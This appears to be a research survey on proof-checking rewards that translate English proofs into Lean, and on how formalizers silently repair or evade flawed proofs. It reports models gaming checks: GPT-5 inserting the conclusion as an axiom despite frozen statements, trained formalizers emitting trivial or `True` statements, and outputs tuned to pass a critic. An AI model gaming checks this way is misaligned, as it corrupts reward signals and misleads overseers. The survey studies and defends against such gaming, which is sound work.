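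Pressure from the prompt did have some effect. One version hinted that a literal translation might not be sufficient and left out the example of an acceptable failure. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, attributed 17 of 49 wrong answers under that prompt to unfaithful formalizations, compared with 12 of 75 under the other prompts. The numbers are small, and people who checked the judge's work found that it had missed some unfaithful translations.

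In the second arrangement, the model first wrote only the axioms and the theorem. It then received them back with the English and was told to write the proof without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, the new axiom was the conclusion. For problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts at the proof, compared with 1.31 for the others. This suggests that GPT-5 mostly added axioms after an attempt without them had failed.

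DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked version, but sometimes the translation was already wrong. One problem says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further premise connecting Tokyo with those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the two separately, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it still answered "Uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had noted in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Comparing the two stages exposes GPT-5's axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which the judge also missed.

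Separating the stages therefore changed where the unfaithfulness appeared without removing it. Kim and colleagues point out that their design may have caused some of it, because a model that found a first-stage mistake could not go back and fix it.

GPT-5's reluctance to force a false conclusion in the one-pass arrangement is only weak evidence that it would refuse to replace a bad argument with a good one when computing a proof reward. A model asked to prove a conclusion that doesn't follow can succeed only by misrepresenting something, but a formalizer given a flawed proof of a true theorem can succeed honestly by proving the theorem correctly.

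### How training can teach repair

Cornish and colleagues suspect that repair is a side effect of training formalizers to produce correct Lean. The training data alone may be enough to cause it. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* that existing Lean datasets consist almost entirely of correct proofs. When a formalizer is trained on correct mathematics, each example pairs true English with true Lean. The formalizer could do well on these examples either by translating exactly what the text says or by writing the true statement that the text most resembles, and the two approaches would differ only on false inputs.

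Reinforcement learning adds its own pressure, which depends on what earns the reward. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained formalizers to write statements and rewarded them only if Lean accepted the statement and a language model judged it consistent with the English. When they removed the language model's check, the formalizer quickly learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization*, a workshop paper, likewise warns that rewarding type-correct code alone produces vacuous statements. This is evasion rather than repair, since a formalizer that can earn the reward while ignoring the mathematics has no incentive to correct it.

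The consistency check prevents that collapse, but it has not been shown to prevent repair. Huang and colleagues tested it on correct translations and on translations that a language model had deliberately altered, for example by dropping a condition. DeepSeek-V3, the checker used in most of the training, rejected 98.6% of the altered translations of competition problems and 93.5% of those of undergraduate problems. The errors in this test were in the Lean, whereas a repair produces correct Lean from flawed English.

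Retries also make a checker that is usually right much less reliable, because the formalizer can keep trying until something passes. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller checker, rejected 79.7% of the altered undergraduate statements. If its errors were independent, it would have only about a 16% chance of rejecting eight bad statements in a row. Huang and colleagues give the same figure and therefore check only the first candidate that compiles.

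A loop that uses the compiler as its checker can't accept a false proof, but it can reward the formalizer for replacing one with a valid proof. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 260,000 broken Lean proofs, each with the compiler's error message and a corrected version. Training on it raised the share of broken proofs that a small Qwen model could fix in one attempt from 1.1% to 27.4%. This skill can improve f, because formalizers make many Lean mistakes that have nothing to do with the English proof. But the examples contain no English proof, and a repair counts as successful if it compiles, so a formalizer trained this way gets no practice in telling its own mistakes from the author's. The corrected transposes in the *LeanSide* audit came from a loop of this kind.

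### Rewarding what can be proved

Some training goes further and favors statements that a prover can prove. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into a Lean statement and then looks for a proof. They started with Kimina's formalizer and trained it in two rounds.

The first round uses GRPO with 14 candidate statements per problem. A candidate gets one point if Lean accepts it, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and another if a language model judges that it translates the problem appropriately. The total reward is

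r = R_sem + R_ver

where R_sem is the judge's point and R_ver is Lean's. Because the points are added, a candidate that compiles but changes the meaning still gets 1 out of 2. In *FormaRL* it would get nothing.

In the second round, candidates that pass both checks go to a prover. Direct preference optimization then trains the formalizer to prefer statements the prover proved over those it didn't. This makes sense if the aim is to solve problems, because a statement the prover can't prove is of little use to the system.

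Whether this round teaches the formalizer to repair errors depends on the judge. For example, an incorrect input might claim that 2 × 54 = 118. One candidate states the equation as written, and another changes 118 to 108. If the judge accepts both, the prover can prove only the corrected version, so the update makes the formalizer more likely to correct errors. If the judge rejects the corrected version, it never reaches the prover and the formalizer doesn't learn to prefer it.

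The judge's instructions require the Lean to represent the constants correctly and to include every condition and objective in the problem. A changed number breaks the first requirement, so the judge should reject the correction. But the translation must also keep the problem's "purpose", and the instructions don't cover problems that contain errors, so a judge that treats 118 as a misprint could reasonably approve 108.

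Yu and colleagues compared judges with human annotations on problems from Gaokao-Formal, their benchmark of questions from China's university entrance exam. Only 73% of the translations that an ordinary language-model judge accepted were correct, compared with 94% for their method, LeanScorer. LeanScorer splits each problem into conditions and conclusions and rates each one separately. A major inconsistency in any part makes the score zero, while minor ones only lower it. A corrected sign or number could count as either. The evaluation measures how well the judges detect bad translations, so it doesn't show how they would treat a correction.

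LeanScorer can also fail to catch theorems that avoid the problem. Kimina and Mathesis sometimes wrote theorems whose goal was `True`, which Lean can prove regardless of the problem. Some passed LeanScorer because the problem's conditions and conclusions appeared in the code. Yu and colleagues excluded these statements from their end-to-end results.

In those results, all four provers solved more Gaokao problems from Mathesis's statements than from those written by human experts. The largest difference was 18.0% against 13.7%. On MiniF2F, an easier set of competition problems, no prover did better with Mathesis's statements. Yu and colleagues suggest that the experts specified every domain and premise in a style the provers had rarely seen in training, and that LeanScorer may have accepted some unfaithful statements. The higher success rate is therefore not clear evidence of better translation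 or of repair.

The second round also did not visibly reduce faithfulness on these problems. The share of Gaokao statements that passed both Lean and LeanScorer on the first attempt rose from 45% to 50%. The exam problems are presumably almost all correct, so training on them would rarely produce a pair like 118 and 108. It would more often favour statements that supply a missing condition, which helps when the text is correct but incomplete. However, the formalizer might then also repair text that is wrong. Testing it on planted errors before and after the second round would show whether the training makes such repairs more common.

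A judge trained for this task might help. *CriticLean* (2025) describes a critic trained to decide whether Lean statements match their English originals, with human experts giving feedback on 4,000 examples, half of them incorrect. The formalizer rewrites its statement using feedback from both the compiler and the critic, so the critic can reject a version that compiles only because its meaning has changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated more incorrect examples by introducing errors into the Lean in correct pairs. A critic trained on such examples learns to detect errors in the Lean, but may miss a mismatch when the Lean is correct and the English is flawed. Its training set would also need examples of that kind, labelled as mismatches.

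Human labels for such examples would also need checking. Tan cites the evaluation of ReForm, a formalizer trained against consistency checks, in which even human experts made semantic errors at substantial rates.

### Choosing a formalizer

A builder can choose between formalizers without measuring ρ and s separately. For each candidate, let a be the share of correct proofs that pass and b the share of the same proofs that pass after someone has planted an error that breaks the argument. Both figures should come from the complete reward system, on theorems like those in training. In the model, b is ρs, and

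f = (a − b) / (1 − b)

In practice b will also include evasions, which is an advantage here because they earn false-positive rewards too.

Suppose formalizer X passes 73% of correct proofs and 10% of broken ones, while formalizer Y passes 93% and 30%. Then f is 0.7 for X and 0.9 for Y, so Y is the better translator. For both, the gap between the two pass rates is 0.63. If 30% of the policy's proofs are valid, however, 76% of the rewards under X go to valid proofs, compared with only 57% under Y, so the gap alone is not enough to choose between them.

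A better rule is to set a minimum for the valid share of rewarded proofs, discard the formalizers that miss it, and choose the one with the largest gap from the rest. If v is the share of the policy's proofs that are valid and T is the minimum, a formalizer qualifies when

b/a ≤ v(1 − T) / ((1 − v)T)

With v at 0.3 and T at 0.75, the limit is 1/7, or about 0.14. X's ratio of 0.14 is just under the limit, so X qualifies, while Y fails with 0.32. If the policy improves until 60% of its proofs are valid, the limit rises to 0.5 and both qualify. The builder can estimate v by having people mark a random sample of the policy's proofs, including proofs that earned no reward.

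The choice of T depends on how much harm false positives do. Systematic errors did lasting damage in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, so a builder should set T high if the formalizer tends to repair the same kind of flaw every time. Repairs do less harm when they are concentrated on a few theorems where every proof passes, and the builder can remove those theorems.

If no formalizer qualifies, translating valid proofs more accurately may not be enough. Since a can't exceed 1, a formalizer that passes more than about 14% of broken proofs exceeds the limit of 1/7 however well it translates valid ones. The builder then has to lower ρ or choose theorems that the formalizer can't prove by itself.

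## Building the translation so that errors survive it

A builder can make silent repairs rarer without changing the formalizer by limiting what the model may write and when. In whole-proof formalization, one model interprets the English, states the claims in Lean and proves them, so it can adjust any claim until the code compiles. The designs below separate these jobs.

### Four choices before the proving starts

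The builder first fixes the theorem's Lean statement so that the formalizer can't weaken it. The statement should contain exactly one `sorry`, in place of the proof, because a second one inside a definition would leave the theorem's meaning open. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) call this rule the single-sorry contract in *SAGE*, a system that translates competition problems into Lean statements. The reward program then has to check that the submitted code proves this exact statement and adds no axioms, but the formalizer can still replace the original proof's argument with a different one.

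Next, the formalizer translates every informal claim into its own Lean statement before any proving starts. A wrong step then has its own statement, so a single call to `linarith` can't skip it. The formalizer also has less reason to adjust a claim, since it isn't trying to prove anything yet.

The builder then freezes the statements by having a program save them and reject later edits. Otherwise, after failing to prove 2 × 54 = 118, the formalizer may change 118 to 108. Freezing blocks repairs made in response to a failed proof but preserves any that the formalizer made in its first translation. Kim and colleagues saw both problems when they locked a model's translation. GPT-5 got around the lock by adding axioms, and DeepSeek-R1 left the translation unchanged but had already mistranslated a premise.

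Finally, a separate prover tries to prove each statement without seeing the English, and it may not edit the statement. A false claim now fails unless the formalizer mistranslated it, however good the prover is. The prover can still choose how to prove a true claim.

### ProofFlow

Cabral and colleagues released ProofFlow, a system with most of these features, in October 2025. It works in three stages.

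A language model first turns the theorem and its proof into a dependency graph. The nodes are the theorem's conditions, any definitions, the intermediate claims and the conclusion. An arrow from one node to another means the second relies on the first. The model also rewrites each step as a self-contained statement. A program rejects graphs that contain cycles or references to later steps.

The formalizer then translates each rewritten step into a Lean lemma that ends in `sorry`. The lemma's only hypotheses are the facts that the graph lists for that step. If Lean reports an error, the formalizer can try again, up to five times in the main experiment. In the last stage, a prover replaces each `sorry` with a proof.

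One of their examples shows why the hypotheses matter. An arithmetic sequence has a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 11. The English proof finds the common difference, d = 3, and uses it to compute a₅ = 17. When the prover could use every earlier fact, it derived a₅ = 17 from the original conditions and the formula a₅ = a₁ + 4d, without using d = 3. With the graph enforced, it could not rely on conditions that the English proof's last step doesn't use.

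Cabral and colleagues score a formalization of n steps as

ProofScore = (1/n) Σ fᵢ cᵢ dᵢ

where fᵢ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the Lean statement matches the step. The factor cᵢ is 1 if the step's finished Lean code compiles, and dᵢ is 1 if the step depends on the right earlier steps. A zero in any factor makes the step worth nothing. For example, three compiled steps with ratings of 1, 1 and 0.8 would score 0.93, but only 0.6 if the second used the wrong premises.

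They tested the system on 184 undergraduate theorems, with these results for the stronger models:

| Method | ProofScore | Proofs that compiled completely |
|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow with all earlier steps available | 0.417 | 35.3% |
| Whole proof written directly in tactics | 0.123 | 14.1% |
| Tactics written one step at a time | 0.072 | 0.5% |

The scores exaggerate ProofFlow's lead over the direct methods. ProofFlow gets partial credit for the steps that work, while a directly written proof scores zero if one line fails. The direct methods also used a general-purpose model, whereas ProofFlow used a formalizer and a prover trained for Lean. When its graph is enforced, ProofFlow also gets dᵢ = 1 on every step automatically. The share of proofs that compiled is the fairer comparison, and the step-by-step design still does much better by that measure.

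Most of its remaining failures come from translation. Lean accepted 93.9% of the formalizer's statements, but Cabral and colleagues found that 38.9% of all steps failed because of formalizer errors, mostly because the Lean statement didn't mean the same thing as the text. A reward that required every step to pass would therefore reject most valid proofs.

The test contained no planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often errors are repaired. The rating fᵢ could also miss a repair, because it compares the Lean with the rewritten step that the formalizer receives. If the first model corrects an error while making the step self-contained, the corrected version can earn full marks. A builder should compare the Lean with the policy's original wording.

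ProofFlow found some real flaws by trying to prove the negation of steps the prover had failed on. This revealed a problem in the English for 2.2% of steps. One was an algebraic identity that was wrong by a factor of 3. Another was about the argument of a complex number z but didn't say that z must be nonzero, which many readers would take for granted. Counting every refuted step as an error when computing the reward would mean rejecting proofs for omissions like that one.

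### Formalizing Euclid's *Elements*

Proposition I.6 of the *Elements* states that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other and derives a contradiction. A much shorter Lean proof lays the triangle on its own mirror image. Lean accepts both proofs. Mao and colleagues use the contrast between them to explain what their system, Pistis, is meant to guarantee.

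They define faithfulness through five necessary conditions:

- Coverage: the pieces into which the system splits the English proof, joined in order, reproduce the whole text.
- Atomicity: each piece makes one assertion, possibly with some stated assumptions.
- Atomic faithfulness: the Lean version of every assertion and assumption means what the English means.
- Order: the assertions appear in the Lean proof in the same order as in the text.
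- Citation: if a piece cites a proposition, that proposition appears in the Lean proof before the piece's assertion.

Scripts check the conditions on coverage, order and citation. A person or a language model, which Mao and colleagues call the oracle, checks the other two conditions. Mao and colleagues say the conditions don't guarantee faithfulness, and that complete faithfulness is impossible because a formal proof has to fill gaps the author left.

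Pistis first splits the text, without looking at any Lean, and then writes a Lean claim for each piece. Once the oracle approves the claims, a script saves them and the proving model loses write access. The model then proves the claims in order, and each must pass before it can start the next. It may insert helper steps between the frozen claims. If an automated solver can't prove a claim within 30 seconds, the model breaks the claim into smaller lemmas.

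This search finished all 45 runs, three on each of 15 propositions. The same model without the search tools solved 6 of the 15 within 12 hours per attempt. Both versions started from the approved claims and had to leave them unchanged, so the experiment supports the search method but doesn't measure the effect of freezing them. The search cost $15.60 per successful proof. At that price, checking eight proofs for each of 1,000 theorems would cost about $125,000, excluding the oracle.

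Pistis can refute a step of an invalid proof by proving that the step contradicts the theorem's hypotheses or by finding a configuration that satisfies the hypotheses but makes the step false. Mao and colleagues demonstrate each method on only one example. They also show Pistis accepting valid proofs that differ from Euclid's.

Pistis also makes some repairs, but it records them. In Proposition III.35, two lines cross inside a circle. Euclid treats the case where both pass through the center and the case where neither does, but omits the case where only one does. Pistis added the missing case and marked it with a comment. A builder could use these comments to decide whether to withhold the policy's reward when a proof needed an addition.

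### What happens to proofs A and B

The four choices catch flawed proof A, because no prover can prove its false claims. Flawed proof B still passes if the formalizer leaves out its false reason, that the product of any two integers is even. Freezing the remaining statements doesn't help, because they are true and the prover finds the correct reason in Mathlib.

The textbook steps that Xie and colleagues collected have the same limitation. Some include a note of the author's method, but the check doesn't use it, so a proof by any other method counts equally. To catch proof B, a builder has to make the check depend on the stated reason, and there are three ways to try.

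### Allowing only the premises the author cited

ProofFlow's restriction catches some invalid inferences between true claims. Suppose a theorem assumes that x is positive, and the proof says, "x² = 4, so x = 2."

```lean
theorem all_premises (x : ℝ) (h0 : 0 < x) (h1 : x ^ 2 = 4) :
    x = 2 := by sorry   -- true
theorem cited_only (x : ℝ) (h1 : x ^ 2 = 4) :
    x = 2 := by sorry   -- false at x = -2
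```

The English is the same whether the author forgot about negative roots or thought it obvious that x is positive. The second statement correctly exposes the mistake if the author forgot, but rejects a valid terse proof otherwise.

Cabral and colleagues provide the only figures here on how restricting premises affects the prover's completion rate. With their stronger models, the prover completed 74.2% of steps under the restriction and 68.1% without it, so having fewer premises may have helped by narrowing the search. With the weaker models, it completed 35.8% under the restriction, but the effect is unclear because the paper gives both 39.1% and 32.8% for the unrestricted version. These totals are for ordinary proofs and don't show how many terse steps failed because a premise was missing.

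The restriction doesn't catch proof B, because the prover can use a Mathlib lemma to prove `Even (n * (n + 1))` without any premises. A builder would also have to restrict the library, and even then the prover may find another proof. Pistis uses a short list of geometric axioms instead of Mathlib, and the mirror-image proof of Proposition I.6 uses one of those axioms.

### Translating the stated reason as a claim

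The second remedy is to treat every reason the author gives as a statement to prove. For proof B, this produces `∀ a b : ℤ, Even (a * b)`, which is false, so the proof fails.

Pistis has an optional stage that does this. A script turns each stated assumption into a separate Lean claim and tries six automated tactics on it. The tactics failed on 33 of the 311 assumptions in the 92 propositions, about 11%. Mao and colleagues call these gaps and pass them to the slower search. A reward without that second search would have counted them as failures, even though the text is a classic and mostly sound.

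A stronger prover can reduce that problem, but it can't help when a stated reason is literally false but harmless. For example, an author may write that a continuous function attains its maximum when the function in the proof is clearly defined on a closed interval. The general statement is false, since f(x) = x has no maximum on the real line, but the argument is fine. The formalizer has to decide whether to add the missing condition. If it can add conditions freely, it could also replace "any two integers" in proof B with "any two consecutive integers".

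Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, apply a similar rule without Lean. Their system rewrites an answer as a series of states, each a list of what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem, and any premise must be in the list before a step uses it. Language models then judge whether the justification accounts for the whole change, so a step can fail even if the new state is true.

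They planted one error in each of 95 proofs and compared these judges with the same model judging each proof as a whole:

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by step judges | Caught by whole-proof judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |

The format helped where the argument relied on an unstated or invented fact, and the false reason in proof B is much like an invented citation. This is the best evidence for making reasons explicit. But the table describes the judges and doesn't show how often the rewriting model would repair an error before they see it.

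On 185 expert-level questions, the system declined to certify 80 answers, including 58 correct ones, which were 37% of all the correct answers. Some of the 58 may have rested on bad reasoning, but the system rejected them even after applying two filters meant to excuse harmless brevity. One filter overrules merely pedantic objections, and the other adds standard conventions as explicit, recorded assumptions.

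The strictness also didn't make the certified answers more reliable than those from a simpler method. Of the 105 answers Theoria certified, 91.4% matched the answer key. Two ordinary language-model judges, each limited to its 105 most confident verdicts, reached 92.4% and 93.3%. The differences are too small to be meaningful.

Anyone who borrows this design should remove its repair loop. When a judge rejects a step, the rewriting model may correct the proof and submit it again, so the version that passes may not be the one the policy wrote.

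### Limiting the prover's automation

The third remedy is a weaker prover. If it has only `ring`, `linarith` and similar tactics, it can't find Mathlib's lemma about n(n + 1), and proof B fails. But the valid terse proof that calls n(n + 1) a product of two consecutive integers also fails, because the prover needs the same lemma to verify it.

Xie and colleagues show how often provers can fail on valid steps. Each of their textbook steps has a known Lean proof, so every failure is due to the prover. Combined, the standard tactics they tried proved 11.2% of the steps. Small trained provers reached 32% to 35% with eight attempts per step. On a sample of 280 steps, the two best general-purpose models reached 87.9%.

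So a reward limited to standard tactics would reject almost nine in ten of these valid steps. Even the best models would leave many complete solutions unrewarded, because all nine steps of a typical solution would pass only about 31% of the time if the steps were independent. These problems come from mathematical analysis, which is hard to formalize, and fewer valid steps should be rejected in elementary algebra.

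Limiting automation can keep empty arguments from earning a reward, which the other two remedies can't do. The proof "n² + n is clearly even" makes only one claim, the theorem itself. That claim is present and frozen, and there is no false reason to expose, but a strong prover will prove the theorem, and the empty argument will earn the reward. The builder can prevent this by limiting the prover or removing the theorems it can prove unaided.

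The second and third remedies also work better together than separately. The builder can give a strong prover each stated reason and allow only weak tactics, without library search, for the inference from the reason to the conclusion:

```lean
-- flawed proof B
theorem reasonB : ∀ a b : ℤ, Even (a * b) := by sorry  -- false
theorem stepB (n : ℤ) (r : ∀ a b : ℤ, Even (a * b)) :
    Even (n * (n + 1)) := r n (n + 1)

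-- the valid terse proof
theorem reasonT : ∀ m : ℤ, Even (m * (m + 1)) := by sorry  -- true
theorem stepT (n : ℤ) (r : ∀ m : ℤ, Even (m * (m + 1))) :
    Even (n * (n + 1)) := r n
```

Proof B now fails at its reason, and the terse proof passes. The weak tactics also reject a true but irrelevant reason, such as "n(n + 1) is even because n² ≥ 0", since they can't derive the conclusion from it. This combination is a suggestion that none of the systems described here has tried. It still depends on the formalizer, which has to state the general fact behind the terse proof without supplying a missing fact for Proof B. A policy could also give the theorem itself as its reason, so the builder would still have to handle theorems that the prover can prove alone.

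### Instructions and divided work

Telling the formalizer to preserve errors takes almost no effort, but it is weak protection on its own. The models that Cornish and colleagues told not to correct mistakes still produced evasions, and the *LeanSide* scaffolder corrected students' errors despite similar instructions.

Hirtz and colleagues found that dividing the work can matter much more than adding checks. Under their rule, a formalizer should translate problems without solving them. If a problem asks for a value without giving it, the formalizer should state that such a value exists rather than guess it. A model that wrote each statement in one go put a guessed answer into 72.6% of its statements. Feedback on both syntax and meaning reduced this only to 70.9%.

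They then split the task among four agents. The first restates the question as a claim without solving it, the second lists the definitions, hypotheses and goal, the third writes the Lean code, and the fourth tidies it. Guessed answers fell to 1.0% without feedback and 2.7% with it. Each agent also has narrower instructions, so both the split and the wording of the instructions may have contributed to the drop.

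Guessing an answer is a different fault from repairing a proof, and they didn't test flawed reasoning. But in both cases a capable model solves a problem that it was only supposed to translate. A reward system could divide the work in a similar way by giving the formalizer one claim at a time with its premises and withholding the theorem, so that the formalizer has less information about what the claim ought to be.

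### Feedback on syntax and on meaning

A loop that returns only compiler errors mostly improves compilation. When the four agents worked without answers, such a loop raised the share of statements that compiled from 62.0% to 95.7%. The share that compiled and that an independent judge also found faithful in meaning rose from 29.7% to 42.7%. Among the statements that compiled, the faithful share therefore fell from 48% to 45%.

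Adding a critic that checks meaning raised that share to 53%, but the formalizer can learn to pass the critic's check. In a second experiment by Hirtz and colleagues, where the system did receive the answers, their critic approved 74.7% of statements after compiler feedback alone, and the independent judge approved 75.0%. When the loop used the critic's approval as its stopping condition, the critic approved 93.7%, but the judge approved only 77.3%. The judge has biases too, but a builder should still not measure faithfulness with the critic used inside the loop.

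When computing rewards, the safest arrangement is to let the formalizer retry only while it is writing statements, and never to tell it what the prover failed to prove. Some errors still can't be expressed in Lean, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't match. After a few failed attempts, the program could mark such a step as untranslatable and withhold the reward, though some valid proofs with careless notation would lose their reward too.

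### Training on invalid inputs

A formalizer trained on correct mathematics rarely encounters a false sentence paired with a Lean statement that makes the same false claim. A developer could create such pairs by taking a correct step with a checked translation and introducing the same error into the English and the Lean. For example, 2x = 14 could become 2x = 16 in both, and the formalizer would learn to produce the altered Lean from the altered English.

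Rewarding the formalizer whenever the prover refutes its translation of a corrupted step would be riskier. The formalizer could then earn the reward by detecting the error and writing 0 = 1, which would teach it to grade steps instead of translating them. Paired edits avoid this because the correct output is known. However, they work best for changed numbers and formulas, and false reasons like the one in proof B would need separate examples.

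This remains a proposal as far as the systems in this section are concerned, since all four use existing models without further training. The other measures have some evidence behind them, but little of it comes from flawed proofs translated into Lean:

| Measure | Evidence | Flawed input? |
|---|---|---|
| One Lean statement per claim | Cabral and colleagues; the *LeanSide* audit | Yes, in the audit |
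| Freezing statements | Kim and colleagues, on logic problems | Yes, conclusions that don't follow |
| Only cited premises | Cabral and colleagues | No planted errors |
| Stated reasons as claims | Mao and colleagues | Single examples |
| Explicit premises, judged without Lean | Saldivar and Slivinski | Yes, 95 planted errors |
| Limited automation | Xie and colleagues | No, valid steps only |
| Instructions to preserve errors | Cornish and colleagues | Yes, but no run without the instruction |
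| Divided work, feedback on meaning | Hirtz and colleagues | No, theorem statements only |
| Strong prover for reasons, weak tactics for inferences | Proposed | Untested here |
| Training on paired errors | Proposed | Untested here |

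## Detecting repaired proofs during training and deciding their reward

Even a well-designed translation step will let some repaired proofs through, so a builder also needs ways to find them. The checks that take the least work test each theorem once, or a small sample of proofs at a time, while those that take more examine every proof that compiles.

### Running the formalizer without a proof

In an empty-proof control, the formalizer gets the theorem and its Lean statement but no informal proof. Everything else, including tools, retries and time limits, should match the setup used to compute the real reward. The share of runs that compile estimates s, the chance that the formalizer can prove this theorem unaided. If 12 of 16 runs compile, s is about 0.75. If none compile, s is probably below 0.17, because at that value all 16 would fail only about 5% of the time.

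A formalizer whose instructions assume a proof may stop at a `sorry` when it isn't given one, as AIProver's instructions allow. The control would then estimate s as zero even for a theorem the formalizer could easily prove. To avoid this, the builder can explicitly ask for a proof, or keep the instructions unchanged and supply a proof of an unrelated theorem. The second option estimates ρs directly, since the formalizer can hardly pass without using an argument of its own.

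The control identifies theorems on which a pass is uninformative. In the earlier example, where the formalizer could prove half of the theorems and always fell back on its own proof, removing that half would raise the valid share of rewarded proofs from 42% to 100%. If s were instead 0.5 on every theorem, the control would give no basis for choosing which theorems to remove.

The value of s can't show whether the formalizer repaired a particular proof. Flawed proof B and the valid terse proof are about the same theorem, so they have the same s. A low s doesn't rule out a repair either, because a formalizer that can't prove the theorem alone can still use parts of a flawed argument or work around its flaw.

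The number of theorems the control would remove depends heavily on the system. PutnamBench is a set of 672 university competition problems with fixed Lean statements. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) lists published success rates on it from 1.5% for a small Kimina prover to 99.4% for Aleph, a system of cooperating agents that costs about $68 per problem. The paper's own system, Theo, writes an informal proof from the statement alone and then formalizes it. It solved all 32 problems in a random sample. With a formalizer like Theo, s would be close to 1 on most competition problems, and removing them would leave little to train on, so the builder would have to keep the theorems and examine the proofs.

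### Planted errors in the training batches

The builder can track b, the pass rate of invalid proofs, during training by sending pairs of valid proofs and proofs with planted errors through the reward system along with the policy's own proofs. The builder logs the results but never uses them in an update.

The test proofs can be made from the policy's own recent proofs that a person or a strong grader has accepted, because the method used by Cornish and colleagues requires only that most of the originals are valid and most of the altered versions invalid. Gui and colleagues chose where to edit each proof by having a language model mark its numbers, relations and operators, and substantive steps. A builder should also include edits that give false reasons for true claims, as in proof B, since these are easy to leave out.

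With 200 broken proofs per check, an estimated pass rate of 10% is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, so a rise to 20% would be noticeable. Keeping two sets, one fixed and one drawn from the policy's latest proofs, helps explain a rise. If the pass rate rises on the fixed set, something in the reward system has changed, such as the retry limit. If it rises only on the new set, the policy's proofs have probably become easier to repair.

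Because this test counts passes, it includes every form of repair and evasion, but it misses kinds of error that nobody planted. A builder who also labels the translations should monitor those that fit no label. Gui and colleagues calculate the share of reverted edits only among outputs that clearly kept or reverted the edit. If a formalizer started producing one-line proofs such as `by norm_num`, the calculation would exclude them, and the share could stay flat while b rose.

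### Comparing the Lean proof with the English

To find individual repaired proofs, the builder has to examine the ones that passed. The quickest check is to run the Lean command `#print axioms target`, which lists every axiom a proof depends on. An ordinary Mathlib proof depends on at most three standard axioms. For the version of proof B that assumes its false reason, the list would include `prod_even`.

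This check takes almost no compute, but it detects only that one kind of evasion. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) applied it to 635 published proofs by two provers and found no `sorry` and no extra axioms, except in 11 proofs that used a tactic that trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Yet when the paper scored how closely the Lean statements matched the English problems, it flagged 15.2% of one prover's items on one benchmark as misaligned. The score compares numerical summaries of the two texts, so some of these may be false alarms, and it covers only statements. Still, the result illustrates that a clean list of axioms is little evidence of faithfulness.

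The next check tries to refute the English claims one by one. A prover looks for a counterexample to each step-wise statement, including the stated reasons. For proof B it would find one at once:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ a b : ℤ, Even (a * b) := fun h =>
  absurd (h 1 3) (by decide)
```

The tactic `decide` determines by calculation whether the claim is true. A refutation shows that the English proof contains a false claim, regardless of what the compiled Lean proof did. The check can therefore expose corrected steps, changed reasons and whole substituted proofs, provided that the English proof contains a false claim and the formalizer doesn't correct it again when translating that claim on its own.

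It misses bad inferences between true claims, such as "n(n + 1) is even because n² ≥ 0". It also misses errors disguised as assumptions. *LeanSide* accepts every assumption a student introduces. Under that rule, proof A could begin "Suppose n is even" and contain no false claim, yet prove the theorem only for even integers. A reward system has to check that the proof also covers the remaining cases.

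Refutation can find errors that expert readers have missed. While formalizing a combinatorics paper from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, Theo produced a computer-verified counterexample to one of the paper's lemmas. The main theorem may still be true, but the published proof of a bound it needs doesn't work as written. Theo recorded that bound as an axiom and proved everything else. But Soltani Moakhar and colleagues designed Theo to formalize research, and it would need changes before it could compute a reward, because it repairs informal proofs. One agent looks for weaknesses, and another rewrites the affected passages before Theo translates any of the proof into Lean.

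A structural comparison works in the other direction, from the Lean proof back to the English one, to find missing reasons. A script lists the library theorems that the Lean proof uses, and a language model matches each one with something the author wrote or marks it as routine. For the terse proof, Mathlib's lemma about n(n + 1) matches the phrase "a product of two consecutive integers". For proof B, the lemma matches nothing, because the author cited a different, false fact. The comparison would also have caught the Bernoulli example, where the formal induction used the inequality it was supposed to prove. The builder can also compare dependencies, using a graph like that of Cabral and colleagues to check whether each formal step relies on the same earlier steps as the English one.

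This check reveals little about an argument when tactics such as `linarith` and `norm_num` build the formal proof from small arithmetic lemmas that no author would cite. It also misses a changed number type, because the steps and their order stay the same. And it will flag some valid proofs, because a formalizer may fail to translate a sound argument and prove the theorem its own way. In those cases the structural comparison correctly detects a substitution, but the English proof had no error.

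### Translating the Lean back into English

In back-translation, a model that hasn't seen the English proof describes the Lean code in ordinary language, and a second model compares the description with the English proof. For the repaired version of proof B, the first model would write that n(n + 1) is even because one of two consecutive integers is even, and the second should notice that the reason has changed. A tautology is even easier to notice, since the first model would write that 12 equals 12.

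The first model must work from the code alone, so Soltani Moakhar and colleagues strip out the comments in which formalizers explain what the code is meant to do. Their system makes two blind comparisons of this kind and two direct comparisons between Lean and English, with a different model for each comparison in a pair. Another model dismisses false alarms, and the system rejects the formalization if even one discrepancy is confirmed. They use this procedure on statements. Anyone extending it to proofs should also replace descriptive names, since a name like `prod_even` reveals what the lemma was meant to prove.

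The best available detection rates are also for statements. Mohammad and Sheikh altered Lean statements using fixed rules, such as dropping a hypothesis, and set each method to wrongly flag 3% of the faithful statements. Back-translation caught 58.9% of the altered statements, and a language model that compared the Lean directly with the English caught 63.3% at half the cost. Both did worst on changed number types, catching 40% and 42%. This is unsurprising, since code that rounds every fraction down can look exactly like the English formula.

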